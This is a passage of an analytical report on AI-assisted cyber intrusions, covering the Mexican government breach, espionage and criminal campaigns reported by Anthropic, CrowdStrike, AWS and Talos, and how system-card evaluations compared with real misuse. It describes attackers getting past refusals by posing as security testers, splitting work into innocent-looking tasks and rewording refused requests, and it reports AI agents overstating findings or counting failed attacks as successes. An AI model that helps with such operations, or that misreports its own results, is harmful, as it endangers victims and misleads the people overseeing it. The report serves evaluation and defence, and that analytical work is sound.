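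Even the figures that stayed the same can be misread. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so 195 million taxpayer records cannot each belong to a different living resident. Some may belong to companies or to people who have died, and some people may appear more than once. At the electoral institute, journalists summarizing the intrusion could easily confuse the 13,800 records the attacker took with the tens of millions that Gambit estimated were within reach.

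### Who else has examined the evidence

Gambit had a commercial interest in the story. Claims Journal reports that Gambit released its findings on the day it introduced itself to the public and announced $61 million in funding. In its February post, Gambit used the breach to argue that companies should prioritize recovering from attacks, since "no amount of prevention" would have made this one impossible.

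Unlike the logs in the espionage case, though, the Mexican files have been examined by more than one company. Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in securing industrial systems, to help with the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Oasis Security, working from files it obtained from attacker infrastructure, also concluded that a single person had used Claude against several Mexican institutions. It put the stolen data at about 150 gigabytes, the same figure Gambit gave, and found evidence that the attacker had gained full administrative control of a target system.

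This is good evidence that the files are what Gambit says they are, but it is not fully independent, because Dragos was working on Gambit's investigation and the server that Oasis examined may be one of those Gambit used. Anthropic separately told Bloomberg that it had investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, which confirms that somebody misused Claude but not how much data they stole. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) draws the same contrast between the cases, describing the Mexican one as having a recovered forensic record and the other as known only through Anthropic's own monitoring.

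OpenAI's account is harder to reconcile with the evidence. The company said that it had identified attempts by the operator to violate its policies, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. But Gambit reported that GPT-4.1 had produced thousands of reports about the tax authority's servers, and that the operator had also asked ChatGPT for help moving through networks. OpenAI may have been referring only to requests it recognised as violations. If its statement covered everything the operator did with its models, it would contradict the recovered files.

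The 34 sessions may record only the first part of a longer campaign. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked the server that Oasis examined to a series of intrusions in Mexico and Ecuador whose infrastructure was still active in June 2026. Unit 42 refers to Gambit's findings but doesn't clearly state that the same person was responsible.

The recovered files contain the operator's prompts, the commands, the scripts and much of the stolen data. Two companies inferred that one person was behind the whole attack, and the motive is also an inference. Check Point calls the attack financially motivated, and the forged tax certificates support this, but Gambit said in February that it was not clear what, if anything, the attacker had done with the stolen identities.

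### Evidence of uplift in Mexico

The attack on the water utility is the best evidence that AI did more than speed the operator up. Dragos found no sign that the operator had meant to attack industrial equipment or knew much about it. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server connected to the systems that monitor and control the equipment. It recognised what the server was without any prompting on the subject, judged it an important target and researched how to get in. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the control systems.

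Claude thus supplied knowledge that the operator apparently lacked, within hours of the break-in. But the Monterrey case doesn't support the broader claim, made by a think-tank expert to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), that attackers "no longer need" specialised knowledge of industrial systems. Claude could identify the target, but neither Claude nor the operator could get into it, and doing damage once inside might have required much more expertise. Dragos concluded that current models give attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems.

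For the rest of the campaign, the main gain was speed. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program that served as the operator's main tool inside victims' networks, and kept improving it as parts failed. Claude also turned a basic version of another tool into a professional one in two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut the development of such tools from days or weeks to hours. This estimate is an expert's comparison with typical intrusions, as no one timed this operator working without AI. The large program used only publicly known methods, and Gambit found that each of the attacker's 20 tailored exploits targeted a flaw that was already public.

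The operator's skill is less clear. According to SOCRadar, the files show the operator asking Claude to explain unfamiliar systems and using the answers to continue. But the operator also prepared for weeks and combined two companies' models into one workflow. Cybersecurity Dive, citing Gambit's findings, reports that the operator broke into several of the victims by manual hacking. A beginner could hardly have done all that, so the case is better evidence of what AI adds for a reasonably competent attacker than for a novice.

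The victims' defences also affected how far the attacks got. Many of the compromised institutions had old or unpatched systems and reused credentials. At the Monterrey utility, better patching and stricter credential handling limited the attacker's progress, though Dragos still describes the compromise of the office network as significant. This counts against Gambit's suggestion that prevention could not have helped. It also means the number of victims reflects the security of Mexican government systems as well as the models' ability.

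The manual break-ins could allow a rough estimate of uplift, because the same person attacked similar institutions with and without AI. Researchers could compare how long each attack took and how much data it yielded. This comparison would understate AI's usefulness if the operator attacked the easiest targets by hand and turned to Claude when stuck. If the operator instead attacked the first targets by hand and used Claude for later ones, practice and credentials stolen earlier would have made the later attacks easier, and the comparison would overstate AI's usefulness.

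## How operators and their tools changed with practice

An operator who spends weeks attacking may get better at it. Most evaluations do not measure this, because they give a model a set task and record the result. If practice makes much difference, even an accurate test of a model could understate what an experienced user will do with it a few months later.

To measure the effect of practice, researchers would need a learning curve, a graph of results against experience. This would require the outcome of every attempt, including failures, by the same operator on a series of similarly difficult targets. Researchers would also need the date of each attempt, since the operator might switch to a newer model along the way.

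No public dataset of AI-assisted intrusions appears to meet all these conditions. The session record from Mexico comes closest, with one apparent operator and about seven weeks of commands, but the published accounts give totals rather than weekly success rates. The other evidence is case studies, which describe how operators changed their methods but seldom how often attacks worked before and after.

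### Experience stored in files

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In two espionage cases, the operators built systems that kept improving or accumulating knowledge as a campaign went on.

Anthropic calls one of these groups GTG-20006 and links it to Midnight Blizzard. Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email records from at least eight. Its AI agents monitored its tools' performance, revised those that had stopped being useful and retested them before returning them to service. The operators stepped in mainly to edit the written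 instructions that the agents followed.

The group's constant revision of its tools doesn't prove that it became more successful. Defenders were changing their systems at the same time, so the group may have had to keep rebuilding its tools just to get the same results. Anthropic reports what the group stole over the whole campaign, but not whether later attacks succeeded more often.

The other group, GTG-10007, consisted of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates at a university in Hunan. It targeted about 50 organisations. The group saved its target lists, stolen credentials, progress and standing instructions between sessions so that Claude could resume a campaign. Each round of reconnaissance added results to these records and widened the target list for the next. Some of the work continued while the operators were away, including scheduled document collection by 13 agents.

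GTG-10007 also ran a research programme to find unknown software flaws, in which an agent built up a knowledge base. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a single month. This is a high rate, but measuring a learning curve would also require figures for the months before and after, and a count of how many findings proved genuine. The group did confirm several flaws in its own laboratory.

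Human attackers carry experience from one intrusion to the next, but a model that starts a new session without stored notes retains nothing from the previous one. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike describes in SiliconANGLE an agent that issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes while "we were watching it learn in real time". The agent was adapting to what it found during that intrusion, and those discoveries would not have helped it in the next one unless its harness saved them.

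Experience saved in files can remain useful after the people who gained it leave. A new member of GTG-10007 could in principle have started with everything the group had saved. An evaluation would not measure this advantage if every attempt started with an empty memory, which is necessary for testers to treat the attempts as independent.

### The spread of an operating model

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the multi-agent way of working it had seen in the Chinese campaign of 2025 had spread to "every class of actors we investigated". Its examples include criminals and a lone activist:

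- A French-speaking hacktivist went after 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14 of them.
- An affiliate of the criminal collective ShinyHunters broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work.
- A Russian-speaking criminal group found a method that worked and repeated it, with small changes, against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

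Of the three, the attacks on AI companies come closest to repeated attempts by the same operator. But Anthropic does not say how many of the 30 succeeded or whether the later ones went better. The group never achieved its stated goal of gaining access to an unreleased Claude model.

The report contains little evidence that the attackers learned the design from one another, and Anthropic says the cases were unconnected. Several of the operators downloaded public software that reproduces much of the 2025 design. Others may have arrived at it independently, since dividing a large job among several agents is also common in ordinary programming.

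Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Martin points out that the report has no overall figures for the scale of misuse. It therefore shows that individuals and criminals can run this kind of operation, but not how many do.

None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The operators used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so attackers could adopt the new way of working without the most capable systems. More automation did not always mean more harm. In several of the most serious compromises Anthropic reports, a person directed every step.

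### Four groups of unequal skill

CrowdStrike studied four other groups active between May and August 2026. The table draws on Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises an article in WIRED.

| Working language | Harness | Reported victims |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and English | Custom-built, with one agent directing another | At least 15 organisations, in a campaign against Argentine health care |
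| Chinese | Custom-built | Government targets in Brazil and Colombia |
| Russian | Basic, publicly available | Multiple targets |
| Indonesian | Basic, publicly available | Several Indonesian government domains, one Bangladeshi government domain and some private targets |

*Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that the groups using basic harnesses were less skilled but still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to scaling up such a campaign was the token budget (how much model use the attacker could pay for) rather than engineering difficulty.

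This conclusion makes sense for attackers who don't mind whom they hit. In simplified form,

expected victims = (budget ÷ cost per target) × success rate.

An attacker who has $1,000, spends $2 on each target and succeeds against 1% of them can expect 5 victims. A better harness that doubled the success rate would raise that to 10, but so would doubling the budget and keeping the old harness. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that agents attacking thousands of targets can be profitable even with small success rates. Attacking more targets is no substitute for a better harness when a spy needs access to one particular ministry.

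The four cases are weaker evidence that engineering makes little difference to how well an attack works. The groups chose different victims, and the summaries do not give the number of attacks each group attempted. A skilled group could have had a much higher success rate or compromised better-defended organisations. Bot Mutiny reports Meyers's view that the attacks used no new exploits and relied on preventable security problems. Against victims with such problems, a simple harness may be good enough, and the benefit of a better one would be hard to see.

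### Where less skilled operators got stuck

A case Amazon investigated shows an operator's limits more clearly. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that compromised more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. AWS published the report two days after the last of this activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026).

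Amazon rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and produce commands, and the tools together looked like the work of a well-resourced development team. But the break-ins relied on weak passwords and exposed management pages, not on flaws in the firewalls. In several organisations the attacker then took the complete database of user credentials.

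The attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated methods. The attacker's own notes list targets that had already been patched, services that were closed and flaws that did not apply to the target system. The AI's commands were technically accurate, but when conditions differed from the plan, the attacker could not repair a failed exploit or find another approach, and usually moved on to an easier victim.

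The case is therefore good evidence that AI increased the scale of the operation, but much weaker evidence that it gave the attacker deeper skill. Amazon describes the same weakness throughout and does not report that the attacker overcame it. Five and a half weeks may have been too short for the attacker to improve, and Amazon assessed the campaign as a whole instead of comparing its beginning with its end.

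Switching to easier targets would also distort an attacker's learning curve. For example, an attacker might succeed against 40% of weak targets and 5% of strong ones. If half of the first 100 targets are weak, the attacker's success rate is about 23%. If the attacker then learns only to avoid strong targets, and 90% of the next 100 are weak, the rate rises to about 37%. The attacker has become better at choosing targets but no better at breaking into them. A researcher who knew only the totals could mistake this for growing technical skill.

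The attacker's AI-written plans also contained expected success rates. Comparing these rates with the actual results would show how well calibrated they were, but Amazon's report does not include that comparison.

Researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, recovered AI logs and related files from a wider range of people. Their report, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, concludes that existing skill largely determines what a person can achieve with AI. Novices could make working malicious tools but could do little to improve them. More advanced users built complex platforms, one of which was used in several campaigns over a number of months.

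In some of the logs, people kept having the same difficulties. In five sessions about a bulk-mail system, the AI spent much of its time fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused, and one basic fault persisted throughout the recorded period. A Brazilian operator with 64 sessions kept asking how to run the code the AI had written, though some of this operator's work may have been legitimate security testing. Users who hand every problem to the model may learn very little, even over many sessions.

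These findings appear to conflict with Anthropic's statement that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", and with the weak link between skill and risk among the accounts it banned. Part of the conflict arises because Anthropic's risk score reflects how concerning an account is, while Talos looked at how well the resulting tools worked. Talos also judged people's skill partly from the logs and tools they left behind, so some correlation between skill and tool quality was almost inevitable. Amazon's case fits both findings, since the attacker reached hundreds of devices but could not get past stronger defences.

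### Borrowed and custom harnesses

Operators can skip some of this learning by using a harness someone else has built. The security writer Daniel Miessler maintains an index of open-source harnesses for offensive security work. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) reports that the index listed 154 harnesses in November 2026. Published investigations had found 14 of these in real attacks by 26 groups and tied 7 to confirmed breaches.

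The figures show that borrowing is well established. Attackers may also have used some of the other 140 harnesses, since investigators often can't tell which software an attacker used. The share of attackers who build their own can't be estimated from these figures, because the index includes only open-source projects. Miessler says the index has certainly missed some cases and got others wrong.

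In the case studies, GTG-20006 built customised workflows around Claude, while the hacktivist and the group that attacked AI companies used public frameworks. The distinction is not sharp, because the hacktivist also wrote their own tools, and some groups modified public software. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman tracked for Unit 42, in which attackers gave standard tools to autonomous agents. Attackers can therefore coordinate an operation in a new way while using ordinary components.

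Experienced groups also borrow tools. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group using ARTEX, an open-source framework, with models from DeepSeek and another company. According to Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, the group has links to China and has been active since 2021, but CrowdStrike had not seen it use AI-driven intrusion tools before. In 11 days of October 2026, the group directed agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The agents issued over 1,500 commands an hour, compared with about 40 for a person typing.

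Commands per hour measure activity rather than success, which limits what seems a useful comparison of an established group before and after it adopted a new harness. Reported success rates also vary widely with the standard of proof. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations, at most 4.5% of the targets. Trent also cites press comments that about 70% of targets showed confirmed or moderately convincing evidence of intrusion. Neither rate can show an improvement without a comparable figure from the group's earlier campaigns.

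### What evaluations hold fixed

An attacker can change the harness, take longer or spend more when an attempt fails. Evaluators usually fix these conditions in advance so that scores are easier to compare. Google DeepMind's 2025 test allowed 30 commands per challenge, and the Incalmo researchers allowed 75 minutes per attempt. Published tests show that a model's score can change a great deal when these conditions change.

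The harness can have a large effect, as shown by GPT-4o's fivefold difference on CVE-Bench and Claude Sonnet 4's results with and without Incalmo. The security company Lasso tested this more directly by changing only the harness and keeping the model, prompt, tools and targets the same. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results*, the choice between two harnesses affected attack success, reliability and tool use across several leading models. BDTechTalks' *Why benchmarking AI models in a vacuum* concludes that developers are wrong to treat a harness as neutral.

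Lasso's agents also often classified failed attacks as successes. This could matter more in a long campaign than in a single test, because later sessions may build on a false success that the harness saved to its memory unchecked. GTG-10007 told its agents to require evidence for their findings, which may have reduced this problem.

Tests with a strong harness give a better idea of what a well-equipped attacker could do, but they don't always show how much of the ability came from the harness. Cato Networks, a security company, combined two GPT-5.5 models with its own harness. CyberScoop reported that the combination completed the whole attack in six scenarios, in as little as 40 minutes. Measuring the harness's contribution would require results for the same models without it. The Australian Signals Directorate now treats harnesses as a separate matter that organisations should understand,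 calling them an "additional dimension" of AI-enabled cyber security.

Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. With Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 93% if one success in five attempts on a network is enough, but 70% if the attacker cannot risk a failure.

The computing budget had a regular effect on scores in the UK AI Security Institute's ranges, which can be written roughly as

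score = a + b × log(budget),

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the range. Suppose that a tenfold increase in the budget gets a model four steps further through an attack. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens would then add four steps, and going from 10 million to 100 million would add another four. Each further step costs more than the last, but an attacker with a large budget still gains something.

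Token budgets in real intrusions can be far larger than those in published tests. Trent reports that the agents in the ARTEX campaign used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning for a single intrusion. The institute's limit for Claude Mythos Preview was 100 million tokens per attempt. If the pattern continued that far, a budget 14 times as large would add 4.6 steps in the example, because the base-10 logarithm of 14 is about 1.15.

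That calculation is only a rough guide. When an agent rereads its history before every action, its token count includes the same text many times, so the two token counts may not be comparable. The campaign also used different models, and the pattern cannot continue beyond the attack's 32 steps.

### Model, harness or operator

An operator's results can improve because of a better model, a better harness or more practice, and often all three change together. The rerun of the RAND trial, for example, used both newer models and a different harness, so its much better results don't show how much each contributed.

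Even a complete set of tests may not yield a single answer, because the benefit of a harness can depend on the model. Suppose that researchers test two models with two harnesses and get these success rates:

| | Simple harness | Better harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 50% |
| Newer model | 40% | 60% |

The total improvement is 50 percentage points. If the operator changes the model first, the model adds 30 points and the harness then adds 20. In the reverse order, the harness adds 40 points and the model adds 10. Both descriptions are correct, so it would be misleading to say that the model caused a particular share of the improvement.

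On the Equifax replica, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes use ordinary tools to do part of what Sonnet 3.5 had needed Incalmo to do. This suggests that a harness an operator spends months perfecting could lose much of its value when a new model comes out.

Practice is the hardest of the three to isolate. In the RAND rerun, the agents solved all of those challenges without expert prompts, which suggests that an operator's skill added little. But a challenge has a defined target and a clear sign of success. In a real campaign, the operator also has to choose victims, notice when the model is wrong and decide when to give up, all skills a person could learn over time.

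The available records differ in how well they can separate the causes.

| Record | Model version | Harness | Operator's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider's logs | Known | Partly visible | Visible while the operator uses that provider |
| Files from an attacker's server | Often recorded | Often recovered | Visible for the period the files cover |
| Victim's forensic records | Rarely visible | Rarely visible | Visible only if investigators can link several attacks |
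| Controlled tests | Chosen by the testers | Chosen by the testers | Usually excluded |

Controlled tests are best for comparing models and harnesses, because testers can change one and keep the other the same. Provider logs and files from attackers' servers are more useful for studying the effects of practice. If an operator kept the same model and harness for several weeks and had more success against similar targets, practice would be a plausible explanation, whereas an improvement on the day the operator switched models would more likely be due to the new model. Summary figures don't separate these effects. The rise in risk scores among banned accounts, for instance, could partly reflect stronger models even if the attackers had learned nothing.

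Researchers would also need to combine one provider's logs with evidence from victims and other AI companies. According to Bot Mutiny, the Chinese-speaking group in CrowdStrike's study mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, along with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a DeepSeek model, and reached Claude through an intermediary service that could switch to other AI tools. In Anthropic's logs alone, such a group could appear to stop or suddenly improve when it had only moved some of its work elsewhere.

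## What published evaluations had said before the intrusions

System cards have publication dates, so readers can compare what a developer wrote about a model with what attackers later did with it. Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison for AI-assisted intrusions, but system cards are available for most of the models that the Chinese espionage group and the Mexican operator could have used.

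The comparison is approximate because Anthropic has not named the Claude version used in the espionage campaign. The table therefore lists several models available at the time.

| Date | Event | Developer's published view of the model's cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 | No system card |
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Not catastrophically risky |
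| August 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.1 | Slightly better than Opus 4 |
| Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic detects the espionage campaign | – |
| End of September 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unable to run mostly autonomous or advanced operations |
| End of December 2025 | The intrusions in Mexico begin | – |

### The tests of Claude 4

In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy set no formal threshold for cyber capability at any level, but it described some scenarios that worried it. In one, AI would let elite attackers run many more operations in parallel, possibly using a harness built by experts. In another, unskilled criminals would carry out many more small attacks. In the most severe, AI would raise a poorly resourced state to the level of the best state hackers. Anthropic thought this would most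 likely happen through discovering new flaws and developing exploits.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected about four months later resembled the scenario of parallel operations. An organised state group used its own harness to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic had therefore foreseen this kind of misuse, although its scenario concerned attacks that cause catastrophic economic damage, which the campaign did not cause.

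Most of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once in 30 attempts.

| Type of challenge | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Cryptography | 8 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Insecure software on a remote server | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Analysing compiled programs | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Networks of several machines | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

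This way of scoring is generous, since a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt will pass 79% of the time given 30 independent attempts. If the tests understated the danger, it was probably not because they allowed too few attempts.

Anthropic used challenges from Irregular, a security company then called Pattern Labs. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* gives the same numbers of successes as the system card, 31 and 25, but out of 48 challenges instead of 58, so one of the documents probably contains an error. Irregular found that Opus 4 was much better than earlier models at multi-step attacks. But both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had trouble sticking to a plan after an unexpected obstacle, unless they had extensive help from a harness. In one test, Sonnet 4 found that a folder was missing, created it, and then abandoned the plan that needed it. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations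 of Claude 4* (2025), published in July, repeats the warning about long plans but also describes models as approaching human-level offensive ability in some scenarios.

The espionage group's harness made up for the models' difficulty with planning. According to Anthropic, it tracked the state of each attack, moved the work from one phase to the next and combined results from different sessions. The testers had identified a real weakness, but it was a poor guide to what a model could do when software did much of the planning. Irregular had also seen the models misinterpret the output of their tools. Claude showed a related weakness in the campaign when it overstated its findings, which people then had to check.

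Claude Opus 4.1 was Anthropic's newest model when the company detected the campaign, and Anthropic had tested it much less thoroughly than Opus 4. It ran only automated tests, with no expert red-teaming (specialists trying to draw out dangerous behaviour) and no new tests by outside government partners. It ran only some of its cyber tests, because no formal threshold applied. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 Cybench challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4.

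Light testing makes sense for a small upgrade, but it lets any mistake in judging Opus 4 carry over to Opus 4.1. Anthropic also wrote that Opus 4.1 remained below "ASL-4 thresholds" in every area it had evaluated, including cyber. ASL-4 was a level of safeguards in Anthropic's policy. There was no fixed limit for cyber capability, but someone who read only this summary could have concluded that the model had stayed below one.

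### A judgement published two weeks after detection

The clearest conflict between a system card and an intrusion involves Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic wrote in the model's card that, according to red-teamers' feedback, it seemed "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". In November, Anthropic described a campaign in which Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

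Anthropic had detected that campaign before it released Sonnet 4.5, so the attackers presumably used an older model. Sonnet 4.5 equalled or beat the older models on almost every measure in Anthropic's network tests, so a model that was probably weaker had already done something close to what the card described as beyond Sonnet 4.5.

Part of the conflict comes from the wording. The espionage campaign relied on ordinary public tools, so it was not "advanced" in the sense of requiring new exploits. People also intervened at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. But Anthropic described the campaign as "executed without substantial human intervention", so it is hard to argue that it wasn't mostly autonomous.

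The test conditions explain more of the difference between the evaluation results and the intrusions. Anthropic gave the models a command line and standard security tools but not the Incalmo harness, which it had used in the tests of Opus 4. The espionage group had built a harness for its intrusions. The models failed on five of the nine simulated networks. Anthropic considered this a critical gap in their ability to carry out an attack from start to finish, and said it greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe.

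Anthropic itself had warned in the same card that larger token budgets, better harnesses and repeated attempts might already bring out considerably more ability than the tests had shown. A careful reader would have taken "unable" to mean unable under the test conditions.

Anthropic's investigation of the campaign began in mid-September and took ten days, so some of its staff probably knew a good deal about the attack before the card came out at the end of the month. It isn't clear whether any of them wrote the card's cyber section, which based its conclusion on test scores and the red-teamers' feedback.

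Anthropic's main conclusion in the card was the more limited one that current models could not yet substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic events caused by cyberattacks. Neither the espionage campaign nor the Mexican case refutes this, because neither was a catastrophe on the scale Anthropic had in mind. But a bank or a tax authority also needs to know about serious attacks that fall short of catastrophe, and it could learn little about those from Anthropic's conclusion.

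### What the refusal tests covered

The Sonnet 4.5 card also includes tests of whether models would refuse to help with malicious work in Claude Code. Anthropic ran these tests with the extra instructions it gives the model in normal use.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused openly malicious requests | 98.9% | 100% |
| Refused innocent-sounding requests involving malicious files | 95.3% | 96.3% |
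| Helped with legitimate defensive work on similar files | 79.3% | 91.6% |

The espionage group presented its work as defensive testing by a security firm and divided it into tasks that looked legitimate on their own, so these figures could make Claude Code seem harder to misuse than it was. Such requests contain no openly malicious instruction and often no malicious file. They resemble the legitimate work in the last row, where a refusal counts as a failure. Anthropic had to notice a pattern across many requests to catch the group, and it says the sustained nature of the attack eventually led to its detection.

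The refusal rates also come from separate test cases, whereas an attacker can reword a refused request and try again. Claude's initial refusal in Mexico delayed the operator only briefly.

### The models used in Mexico

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, the second model the Mexican operator used, without a system card. The day after the launch, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had not published the usual safety report and apparently did not plan to (AllSides, 2025). An OpenAI spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

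OpenAI had a formal cyber threshold at the time. It judged that o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models released the same month as GPT-4.1, did not reach the "High" level in cybersecurity. That judgement does not cover GPT-4.1.

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier, but it was still useful to an attacker. A system card with the usual cyber tests might not have helped much. In the Mexican attack, GPT-4.1 wrote reports on a victim's servers, which takes skill at summarising technical material and picking out what matters. A model can have that skill without being able to exploit any flaws.

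Accounts of the case mostly refer just to Claude or Claude Code, so it is less clear which Claude model the operator used. Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4.5 were both available when the intrusions began. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic (2025) described the model's strengths as mainly software engineering and tool and computer use. Those are the abilities the operator needed most when Claude was writing and repairing attack software.

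Scores that Anthropic published in April 2026 suggest that the models had improved quickly. According to *Cybench*, a web page summarising the scores, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 89% of individual attempts on 35 of the benchmark's challenges. In August 2025, Opus 4.1 had solved only 18 of 35, even though one success in 30 attempts counted as solving a challenge. If the operator used Opus 4.5, the evaluations of Opus 4.1 were already a poor guide by the time of the attack.

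*Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, concludes that the model would give "only limited help to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator". The Mexican operator seems to have been moderately skilled and got a great deal of help from Claude. If the operator used Sonnet 4.5, the attack conflicts with Irregular's conclusion.

Irregular had based its conclusion on the model's failure to solve most of the hard challenges. But many of the victims in Mexico had old or unpatched systems, and attacking those rarely requires a model that can solve hard challenges. A model that does easier work quickly can save an operator weeks, and a count of unsolved challenges does not measure the time saved.

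### Anthropic's retrospective

When Anthropic announced the espionage campaign in November 2025, it said its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities "doubling in six months". It had predicted that these capabilities would continue to develop, but said the speed at which they had done so at scale stood out.

In its system cards, Anthropic wrote in May that it expected future generations of models to improve, and in September that the improvements might come quite quickly. It had a general reason to expect this, because Claude's skill at capture-the-flag challenges had been a by-product of making it a more useful assistant, as Anthropic explained in a post from around the release of Sonnet 4.5. Any progress in programming was therefore likely to make Claude better at hacking too.

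Anthropic also cited its own recent argument that AI had reached an "inflection point" in cybersecurity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* dates that argument to October. If so, Anthropic made it publicly after detecting the campaign, so it is weak evidence that the company saw the attack coming, although the tests behind it may well have been older.

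None of the cards for these Claude models predicted when a large attack would happen or gave a probability for one. Anthropic had considered several types of attacker, including states, but considering state attackers is much less specific than predicting that a Chinese group would attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that a major AI-powered attack had clearly been coming, but it similarly doesn't say when the attack had been expected or who the expected targets were.

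The Council also cites experts who predicted in August 2024 that generative AI would be involved in 17% of all cyberattacks and data leaks by 2027. The article presents this as an underestimate, but one campaign against 30 organisations is almost no evidence of AI's share of all attacks. The forecast may also be impossible to check, because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

Anthropic could have measured the trend correctly and still been surprised by the scale of misuse. Suppose an attack has ten stages and fails if any stage fails. A model that succeeds at each stage 70% of the time will complete about 3% of attacks (0.7¹⁰). At 90% per stage, it will complete about 35%. A moderate improvement on single-stage tests would then make the model about twelve times as likely to complete an attack. This example is simplified, and a human who steps in when the model gets stuck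 would reduce the difference.

The scale of misuse also depended on whether attackers chose to build a harness, pay for the model and accept the risk of detection. Anthropic's evaluations could show that the model was capable enough for such a project, but not that a group had already begun one.

### Finding flaws and running an attack

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic's threat intelligence team noted that many commentators focus on the danger of AI developing exploits at scale. The team agreed that this is a danger but saw a more pronounced risk across the whole attack chain, where AI can help attackers work faster, reach more targets and use fewer resources.

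Of the 58 challenges in the Claude 4 system card, 54 tested particular skills, such as attacking a web application or analysing a program, and only 4 involved a network of several machines. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic added a test of reproducing known flaws in real software. It chose to focus on finding and fixing flaws partly because these skills help defenders. Such tests are also easy to score, because a program can check whether an exploit worked.

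Anthropic did consider the rest of the attack chain, however. It described network challenges and simulated networks as its key indicators of catastrophic risk, so it gave them more weight than their number suggests. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* also describes a benchmark designed to test more than single skills. It separates tests of one task, which involve no sequencing or adaptation, from tests of several connected steps and tests of a whole campaign with more than one possible route.

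*CyScenarioBench* lets readers compare a model's skill at building exploits with its skill at coordinating an attack. *It was in the system card* (Bax, 2026), a blog post drafted with help from Claude, collects scores for both from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. In the exploit test, each model had 250 trials to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. The coordination scores come from nine *CyScenarioBench* challenges.

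| Model | Full working exploits in Firefox | Coordinating an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 47.0% |

Mythos 5 scored ten times as high as Opus 4.8 on exploits but only about twice as high on coordination. The Chinese-speaking group in CrowdStrike's study used Opus 4.8 as its main model, although a reader who looked only at the exploit scores might have thought it was of little use to attackers. Modern browsers are unusually hard to exploit, and attackers can often choose much easier targets.

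In one case in Anthropic's report, a criminal went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, an intrusion at an enterprise software company went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. A test that records only whether a model succeeded would give the same score if the attack had taken three days, even though the victim would have had much more time to react.

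Anthropic's evidence for its view is limited because the attackers in its report did not use its strongest models. Their attacks therefore provide little evidence of how much damage a model that is excellent at building exploits could do. If such models become freely available, new exploits could account for more of the risk. Verizon traced a growing share of breaches to software flaws, which is another reason to keep testing how well models build exploits.

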